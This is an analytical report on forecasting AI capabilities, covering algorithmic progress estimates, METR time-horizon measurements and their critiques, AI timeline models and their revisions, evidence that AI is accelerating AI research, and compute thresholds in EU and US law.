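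*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on the idea that algorithms improve at a single rate. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over a decade. The paper could account for about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels, a figure that requires extrapolating its experiments by about five orders of magnitude. Replacing LSTMs with transformers produced 72% of the gain the paper measured, in orders of magnitude. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the decade may have been just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware.

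Gains that depend on larger training runs would slow if compute growth slowed. But Epoch AI thinks better training data explain much of the other gains, and developers might be able to keep improving the data even when chips are scarce.

Bengio and colleagues' range for gains in algorithmic efficiency, twofold to sixfold a year, compounds to between 16-fold and about 1,300-fold over four years. Matching Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, would then require 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the slow rate and 4 × 10²³ at the fast one. Only the slow-rate figure is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI's range is wider, with an 80% chance that the annual rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

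### From compute to performance

Developers usually predict a model's capabilities from its compute in several stages. They first predict the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and researchers have tested this relationship many times. Predicting a benchmark score from the loss is less reliable. Developers must then use the score to estimate how the model will perform on longer tasks as an agent, using tools and taking many steps.

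Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the second stage by going back to an earlier study of 46 tasks. When the relationship works well, the score follows

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where x measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on, and a, b and c are constants fitted to smaller models. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, came close to this pattern. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell as models improved, went up and down, or showed too much noise or no trend at all.

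The choice of text used to measure the loss can even reverse a trend. Researchers had trained models on one of two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, and tested them on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Lourie and colleagues compared the same models and answers using two measures of loss. The RedPajama models seemed to improve faster when the loss was measured on text from C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve faster when it was measured on computer code.

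Details of the test also affect the measured trend. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, scores improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, one study appeared to show no trend because the models it tested had too narrow a range of losses.

In one of those two studies, the largest models had only a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Lourie and colleagues also think better techniques might make the predictions more reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks capability very well across model sizes and designs, as long as the training data stay the same. A company that changes little besides size and design can therefore predict its next model's capability better than an outsider can compare models from different companies. But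 if better data cause much of algorithmic progress, as Epoch AI thinks, the training data will often not stay the same over several years.

Pimpale and colleagues tested whether forecasts of benchmark scores get better or worse when a second stage is added. Their one-stage method predicted a score directly from training compute or release date, while their two-stage method first predicted a general measure of ability and then used it to predict the score. Using data on 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted both methods to the older models, predicted the scores of the next group, then added that group to the data and repeated the process.

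The two general measures tried were Elo and PC-1. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. PC-1 is the single number that best summarises a model's results across benchmarks. For the leading models, the table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Method | From training compute | From release date |
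|---|---|---|
| One stage | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Two stages, using Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Two stages, using PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Two-stage prediction did better in three of the four comparisons. An extra stage adds error, but a general measure also averages out the peculiarities of single benchmarks, and here the benefit of averaging was usually larger. The exception was the forecast that first predicted Elo from compute. When Pimpale and colleagues used the models' actual Elo ratings instead of predicted ones, the typical error was only 8 points, so most of the benchmark forecast's 19.7-point error probably came from the first stage. But that test covered all the models, while the one in the table covered only the few leading ones, where chance plays a larger part.

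Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. For models run with the best publicly known tools, they expected 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. According to Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey, the best results at the end of 2025 were 80.9% and 82%, so the first forecast was 6 points too high and the second 16 points too low. They expected 0.73 on RE-Bench, where the best result was 1.13, but that forecast assumed less effort to get the most out of the models. They had warned that their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

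The software around a model is another source of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench Verified problems with a simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. That 29-point gap is larger than any error in the table, and no one could have predicted it from a forecast of training compute.

### How the time-horizon forecast fell behind

The time horizon skips most of these stages, because METR measures it on agent tasks and plots it directly against release dates. For the first version, Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, from choosing the right file in a few seconds to projects of about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on the tasks, tested 13 models on them, and fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Horizons at 80% success were about one-fifth as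 long.

In March 2025, "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" estimated the best model's time horizon at around 50 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at seven months. The table compares later measurements with a projection that doubles every seven months from that starting point, rounded up to an hour.

| Date | Model | Measured horizon, hours | Old trend, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
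| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 3.0 |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 | 7.2 |

The first two figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a running commentary, and the third comes from *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP interview with one of the researchers behind the measure.

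After 20 months, the old trend of one doubling every seven months was too low by a factor of almost four. At that rate, models would not have reached a task length of 27 hours until December 2027, so a plan that relied on it would be 13 months late. If the 3.6-month doubling that Kinniment and colleagues report had held since March 2025, models would have reached about 47 hours rather than 27, so the faster pace probably did not hold for the whole period.

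The last row comes from a different set of tasks, so its figure cannot be treated as a continuation of the earlier ones. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would imply a doubling time of 7.7 months, more than twice METR's own estimate. Likely reasons for the gap are that the new tasks are harder and that the February measurement was very uncertain. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old ones of the same length, the old forecast was even further off than it seems.

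METR had to change the tasks because, according to its *February 2026 progress report*, most of the originals took people eight hours or less. Longer tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. The measure therefore gets less precise as models improve, unless METR's budget grows too.

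Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that the trend might have sped up in 2024. They extended the trend to predict that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, models would reach 167 hours around September 2027 at the recent pace. Even if growth immediately slowed to a doubling every seven months, they would reach it around June 2028, before the predicted range begins. A temporary period of fast growth can bring every later date forward because models keep the ability they gained.

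### Criticism of the measure

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human completion times are too unreliable to support any conclusion. METR had about three successful attempts for each task in the main set, mostly by people its staff knew. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus for speed that only the fastest person on each task could win. Up to two-thirds of those tasks might have appeared in some form in the models' training data. On the half of the tasks that most resembled real work, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time.

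METR did not comment for Witkin's article, but Kwa and colleagues had anticipated some of the objections. They argued that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead to AI that does weeks of software work within a decade. Models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. METR also tested models on problems from its own software, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times, so a horizon reflects how long a task takes a capable outsider who is new to the project. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports that one of the measure's creators has since answered critics and still defends the main findings.

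A constant error in the human times would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Witkin's best argument is that the error may not be constant. An expert might do a one-minute task no faster than METR's testers but need only one hour for a task that takes them ten. If the error grew steadily between those two points on a logarithmic scale, a measured doubling time of seven months would mean a true one of about 11 months.

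METR could also have underestimated the rate of progress. ErnestScribbler points out that it may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical engineer. Testing this would require data that METR has not published. His reanalysis also found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This unevenness may have exaggerated progress in earlier years, but it cannot explain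 the gains since March 2025, because the best models were already past 30 minutes by then.

A more basic objection is that nobody has a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in ability. According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a model's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of its total score on METR's tasks, so a steady rise in the score appears as exponential growth in hours. If hours measured ability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined.

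This is a good reason not to call AI "twice as capable" when its time horizon doubles. It matters less to a regulator who wants to know when models will be able to complete week-long software tasks, since that question is about task length in hours.

Naam challenges METR's task-length trend, arguing that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. In OpenAI's internal data, task lengths at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of that trend would predict. By September, the extended trend implied 26.7 hours for the best model, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. Part of this difference may arise because the best model belonged to another company.

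METR's November update includes some tasks that are hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Both results show that models are weaker at these tasks, but a single round of testing cannot show how quickly they are improving.

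### Where progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure's earlier results and checked how well they predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date.

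On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up. Two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best.

The acceleration therefore does not appear on every measure. The three measures that show it mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. WeirdML also involves programming, but it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models much for those conditions. The acceleration may therefore depend on whether companies train for a skill, rather than on the subject. Progress on WeirdML may also have accelerated without Epoch AI detecting it, because Epoch AI had only about a year of results from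 before reasoning models.

The agreement among the other three measures may be weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in benchmark design could produce the same apparent acceleration in several measures at once. Some evidence comes from outside benchmarks. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. But that figure also relies partly on Epoch AI's index.

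Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate, because several curves that keep getting steeper fitted nearly as well as the two straight lines. The choice of curve hardly matters for a short forecast. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 3.2-fold in six months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, they will grow 3.3-fold, a difference too small for current measurements to detect. Over two years, however, the first assumption gives growth of about 100-fold and the second about 1,400-fold.

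## Timeline models and the assumptions that drive them

Several curves fit today's measurements about equally well, so anyone predicting when a capability will arrive several years from now has to choose one. A timeline model makes that choice explicit. Its designers start from measured trends, assume how those trends will continue and how much capability a milestone requires, and calculate a date.

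Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a model with only three inputs. They want to know when there will be an automated coder, an AI for which the leading company would sooner lose all its human programmers than give up AI for programming. They measure coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that U − 1 doubles at a steady pace. The time until the automated coder arrives is then

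T = D × log₂[(U_required − 1)/(U_now − 1)]

where D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That means about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time:

| Change | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
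| Doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 4 now instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.04 now instead of 2 | April 2030 |

Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4 on average in April 2026. The 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, which METR thinks came out too low. Uncertainty about how much AI helps today therefore moves the date by two and a half years, far more than the choice between 20 and 32 does.

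The designers give each input a range instead of one value, which turns a single date into a distribution. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the date by which the milestone has arrived in half of the runs. The spread of dates shows the designers' uncertainty about the inputs, but not the chance that they chose the wrong equations.

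### From brains to time horizons

Early models used the human brain as a benchmark. Cotra's bioanchors model of 2020 estimated how much compute it would take to train something comparable to a brain and when developers could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the forecasts of spending and chip prices held up well. But Cotra assumed, based mainly on one paper on image recognition, that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Compounded over ten years, the difference is a factor of more than 4,000. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which brought the median forecast forward by ten years, to 2043.

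The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on time horizons instead of the brain. Its main model, presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), starts with projections of the leading company's computing power and staff.

The designers then estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. They simulate a history in which AI gave researchers no help, and use it to match each past time horizon to an amount of effective compute. They extend that relationship to the time horizon they think an automated coder needs, which gives the effective compute required. The model uses the time horizon only for this estimate.

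The model next estimates automation, the share of coding tasks that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The designers fix the curve so that it matches their estimate of today's uplift and reaches 100% at the automated coder milestone. More automation adds coding labour, but with diminishing returns, since four times as many coders working in parallel count as only about twice the labour. Experiments also need compute, so labour alone cannot speed them up indefinitely. Total research effort, R, is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

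Research effort improves the software's efficiency, S:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

Here β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R/S^β. If β is 0.5 and software becomes 100 times as efficient, research effort must be ten times as large to keep the same growth rate. Better software raises effective compute, which increases automation and therefore R. Progress speeds up if R grows faster than S^β.

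Once AI has taken over coding, the main question is how fast its research taste improves. In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's estimates, better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed shorter than the one before. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, and continued progress would depend more on additional compute.

### Which inputs matter most

The model has 33 parameters, and its designers say only some rest on data. The most influential is d, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. If the first doubling takes τ orders of magnitude of effective compute, the second takes dτ, the third d²τ, and so on. When d is 1, the horizon grows exponentially with each order of magnitude. When d is below 1, it grows faster and eventually becomes infinite. Changing d alone can shift the predicted arrival of the automated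 coder by two decades, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

The required time horizon also matters, by an amount that depends on d. Kokotajlo originally thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks of about three working years, and Lifland thought about 125. Those horizons are 12.6 and 17.9 doublings from one hour. If d is 1, Lifland's requirement takes 43% more orders of magnitude than Kokotajlo's. If d is 0.92, it takes only about 20% more, because later doublings are easier. People can therefore disagree widely about the requirement and still give similar dates, as long as they agree about d.

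Kokotajlo also ran his own estimates with d set to 1, and this change of curve moved the forecast for the automated coder back five years, from 2029 to 2034. When he then extended the trend from recent models, which had a shorter doubling time of about four months, the forecast moved four years earlier, to 2030.

Thomas Kwa of METR objects that nobody knows what a three-year time horizon would mean in practice. It might mean doing a three-year project with as much feedback as a manager gives an employee, or with much less. His simpler model leaves out the time horizon and has eight parameters. He assumes that software efficiency currently grows fivefold a year and that AI never fully automates AI research. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

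The most important inputs in Kwa's model are β and the effective compute needed for further automation. He thinks raising the automated share of research tasks from half to 73% could take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. Although his model is quite different from the AI Futures Project's, it gives a date not far from theirs, which is somewhat reassuring. But Kwa took his inputs largely from other timeline models and from asking around, so both models could contain the same mistakes. He also couldn't test his model on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

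### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous forum user, published a critique of an earlier model, the one behind AI 2027. That model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder. In 45% of its simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less effort than the one before (d = 0.9).

titotal's main objection was to the shape of this curve. If the first doubling takes t₁ months, infinitely many doublings take t₁/(1 − d) months. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The present time horizon does not appear in the formula, so the date would be the same if today's AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones.

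In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the AI Futures Project argued that how easily the horizon doubles should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This addresses the nanosecond example but does not help anyone choose d, and using 0.92 instead of 0.9 for d delays the date when the horizon becomes infinite by a year.

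titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it did not fit the past. The faster-than-exponential curve missed earlier time horizons, and the model implied that old AI systems had slowed research down. Much of this came from a bug. The model took AI to be speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the superhuman coder, and it had to fill in the values between. It took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which gave 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean to the gain above 1, so to 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1 back, which gives 1.87. The bug made AI look far more helpful than intended in the years before the milestone.

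The group acknowledged the bug, which had made the median nine months too early, and paid titotal $500. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the median with Lifland's estimates from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. After the bug fix, the faster-than-exponential curve fitted past data much better, but the exponential curve fitted worse. The group admitted that the improvement was luck, since nobody had checked the fit before publication.

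It defended the curve and said that 45% had been too low, for two reasons. The first was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must shoot up at some point. The second was that long tasks depend on a common set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI good enough at these to do a 1,000-year task should need little improvement to do a 2,000-year one.

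Neither argument establishes when the curve should start to steepen. Lifland guessed that it should start somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. When he estimated the difficulty of each doubling without looking at what his answers implied, they suggested that the model's curve steepens too early. He kept the curve because he could not find a better one that was as simple. titotal had also suggested that the recent speed-up might be a blip or a new, faster exponential, and the group agreed that the speed-up was not strong evidence for a steepening curve. Epoch AI later found that two straight lines fit best, which also weakens the case for a steepening curve.

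### Four revisions in a year

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the AI Futures Project team was working on the AI 2027 scenario.

With Lifland's median estimates and a steepening curve, the new model of December 2025 moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of that delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before the milestone. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, as did accounting for the compute that experiments need. New parameter estimates added the rest. Most of the revision therefore came from rethinking the model, not from new evidence. Kokotajlo felt that the automated coder could not be more than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model.

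By April the forecasts were moving the other way. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four main reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*: a new version of METR's time horizons, results for three more models, a faster estimate of the current doubling time, and a lower requirement for the automated coder. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also cut the required horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement shortens the forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or six months if each doubling takes four months.

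These reasons overlap. Opus 4.6 was one of the three new models, it supported the faster doubling time, and it led Kokotajlo to lower the requirement. METR's measurement of it was extremely uncertain. If the model was less capable than it seemed, several inputs were wrong in the same direction.

In August the group added two more ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder requires, one based on coding uplift and one on AI companies' revenue. The table shows how the median date for the automated coder changed.

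| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's August forecast had an 80% chance of falling between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

With Kokotajlo's estimates, the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. If he already had a general sense that the automated coder was about a year away, this bias alone would make the methods agree.

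In November, METR assessed Anthropic and estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as it had been historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now thought that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

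They reached this conclusion partly by extending simple trends. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028. They also kept only the AI Futures Model simulations with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November, which gave a median of February 2027. Requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well made the date later, because it implied slower growth since May.

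The filtered result deserves less weight than the others. A model that gave the observation less than a 4% chance may have the wrong structure, and filtering cannot correct that because it only selects the runs with the most aggressive inputs. METR also said it would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were as low as 1.3, in which case most of the discrepancy would disappear. The forecasters considered whether different parameter values or changes to the model itself could explain the error, but reached no strong conclusion.

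A less rigorous model can turn out to be more accurate. If a SAR arrives in 2027, the buggy model behind AI 2027 will have been closer to the truth than the more careful one that replaced it, because its mistakes will have offset other factors that its designers, like nearly everyone else, had underestimated.

### Were the revisions predictable?

Forecasters fail the test for predictable revisions if they expect their forecasts to move, on average, in one direction. On 30 December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would revisit his forecast in one to three months and expected to move towards somewhat shorter timelines. He had private information that supported such a move. He then moved his median about a year and a half earlier.

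This looks like a failure of the test. He may have thought that his forecast was more likely to move earlier but that a move later would be larger, so that the two balanced out. Medians can also drift in ways that averages should not. But he said the private information favoured shorter timelines in expectation, so it is hard to see why his December forecast didn't include all of it.

The overall record is less damning. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later twice and then earlier three times. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, the three revisions of 2026 would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. Lifland's revisions were also small compared with his stated uncertainty, which in December ran from mid-2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th.

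The November surprise is better evidence of overconfidence, but it is only one event. Because the forecasters share a model, their separate distributions do not count as separate events. The question also changed slightly in August, when the forecasters made clear that they were predicting what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. Some of them had already assumed this, but the published notes implied that they had allowed for delays.

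In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about forecasters in general. He thinks many of the November revisions should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their internal work was going. Forecasters had reasons to discount companies' claims about themselves, but if they thought the claims were probably true, they should have made most of the revision before METR confirmed them.

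### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used the same METR assessment to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Her reasoning shows how a modest uncertainty can grow over a series of inferences.

Overall progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If progress speeds up while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. Let m be the factor by which overall progress speeds up, and let k be the growth of compute divided by the growth of algorithmic efficiency before the acceleration, both in orders of magnitude. Algorithms must then improve m + (m − 1)k times as fast as before. For a doubling, Cotra gets about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to a k of 0.5 to 1. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size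 of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers need compute for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute continues on its previous trend, labour must rise by the square of the increase in output. Algorithms that improve two to three times as fast therefore require four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which is consistent with her estimate, though people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

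Squaring doubles every error measured in orders of magnitude. The table uses METR's range for the overall speed-up and a k of 0.75, the middle of Cotra's range. It leaves out her final adjustment for harder ideas. The last column gives labour a weight of 35% instead of 50%, which is the top of the range in Kwa's model.

| Overall speed-up | Algorithms | Labour, 50% weight | Labour, 35% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
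| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 7.6 | 18 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 20 | 74 |

METR's estimates differ by a factor of 2.3, but the labour estimates in the third column differ by a factor of almost nine. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress also affects the labour estimates. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a doubling of overall progress would imply about 11 times the labour before the adjustment if algorithms had been improving threefold a year, and seven times if they had been improving tenfold.

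The assumption that labour and compute matter equally makes an even bigger difference. If labour's weight were 70%, labour would need to rise about fourfold. At 12%, the bottom of Kwa's range, it would need to rise more than 4,000-fold, which is implausible, so either labour matters more than this or something other than AI labour caused much of the acceleration. For example, if experiment compute also grew to twice the level implied by its old trend, the required rise in labour would fall from Cotra's four to nine times to two to 4.5 times.

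A wrong weight would change the forecast of further progress but not the speed-up that METR measured. With equal weights, doubling labour again makes algorithms improve 41% faster. With a labour weight of 35%, the gain is 27%, and with 12% it is 9%. A high estimate of today's labour uplift can therefore go with a low estimate of how much further labour will help. Someone who took the tenfold figure from Cotra and assumed that ten times the labour means ten times the progress would be combining two incompatible models.

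### How far the acceleration will go

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model already included AI speeding up its own development, is more cautious. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he separates when AI will automate AI research from what happens afterwards. He now expects this automation considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident that it will set off an intelligence explosion.

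He breaks the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. METR's assessment made him think the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of normal progress seems to have added a great deal of labour. He raised his estimate of the third link a little, because some of the faster progress in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI.

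He learned little about the middle link. The acceleration counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But it doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute will cap progress at several times today's pace, because progress hasn't reached that pace yet. The AI Futures Project was itself very uncertain about this in December, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 times for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research.

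Davidson had also been fairly open to an explosion beforehand. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he and Houlden gave a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, after AI took over the research. Their median for r, the returns to software research, was 1.2, but their range of 0.4 to 3.6 included values at which progress would slow down. He still considers both outcomes plausible.

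More sceptical readers can point out that the assessment covers one company, and that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are not public. Mowshowitz accepts that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now see superintelligence in 2027 as the normal thing to expect. Even so, unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if there were nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. Kwa wrote in February that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless people slowed development down or it hit a wall, by which he meant that growth in compute and staff would slow around 2030, with no new kind of architecture and nothing new worth spending money on.

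## Laws that fix compute numbers and dates in advance

When lawmakers write a compute threshold or a start date into a law, they commit to a forecast. The AI Futures Project revised its timelines four times in a year, and lawmakers cannot change a statute that often. The harm from an error depends on who can correct it and how fast.

### Who can change the numbers

| Rule | Threshold, FLOP | Status | Who can or could change it |
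|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Revoked, January 2025 | Secretary of Commerce |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ | Rescinded, May 2025 | Commerce Department |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | State legislature |

The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The American executive order required developers to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, and it set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Diffusion Framework would have required licences to export the most powerful closed models. Under SB 53, developers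 must publish information about each new model above the threshold, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

President Trump revoked the executive order on taking office, and the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Framework two days before companies had to comply with it. Neither federal threshold ended because of a bad forecast, but the order's threshold was high for its time. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released a month after the revocation. No publicly known model therefore exceeded the threshold in the nearly 15 months the order was in force, although companies also had to report on models they were planning.

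The European Commission can change its compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

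Bertuzzi's two articles are more than eight months apart, so the political decision can take longer than the legal procedure. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they roughly tripled in size over that time.

California's procedure is slower. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

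### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. Theirs is a chained forecast with four links:

- The total compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and leans towards the lower one.
- Some share of that compute goes to training.
- The largest training run takes some share of the training compute.
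- Developers divide the rest among smaller models, roughly as they did in the past, which gives a count of models of each size.

The first three links give the size of the largest training run. Suppose AI developers have 10²⁸ FLOP available in a year, use 40% of it for training and put a quarter of that into one model. The largest run is then 10²⁷ FLOP. A twofold error in any of the three estimates changes the size of that run by a factor of two.

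The forecast is for 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Each range spans a factor of about three, which is surprisingly narrow given the uncertainty in compute growth. Over four years, total compute increases about 130-fold if it grows 3.4-fold a year, and about 1,600-fold if it grows 6.3-fold a year. This twelvefold difference mostly affects the size of the largest runs. It shifts the whole range of model sizes up by about one order of magnitude, so only one more tier of smaller models crosses a fixed threshold.

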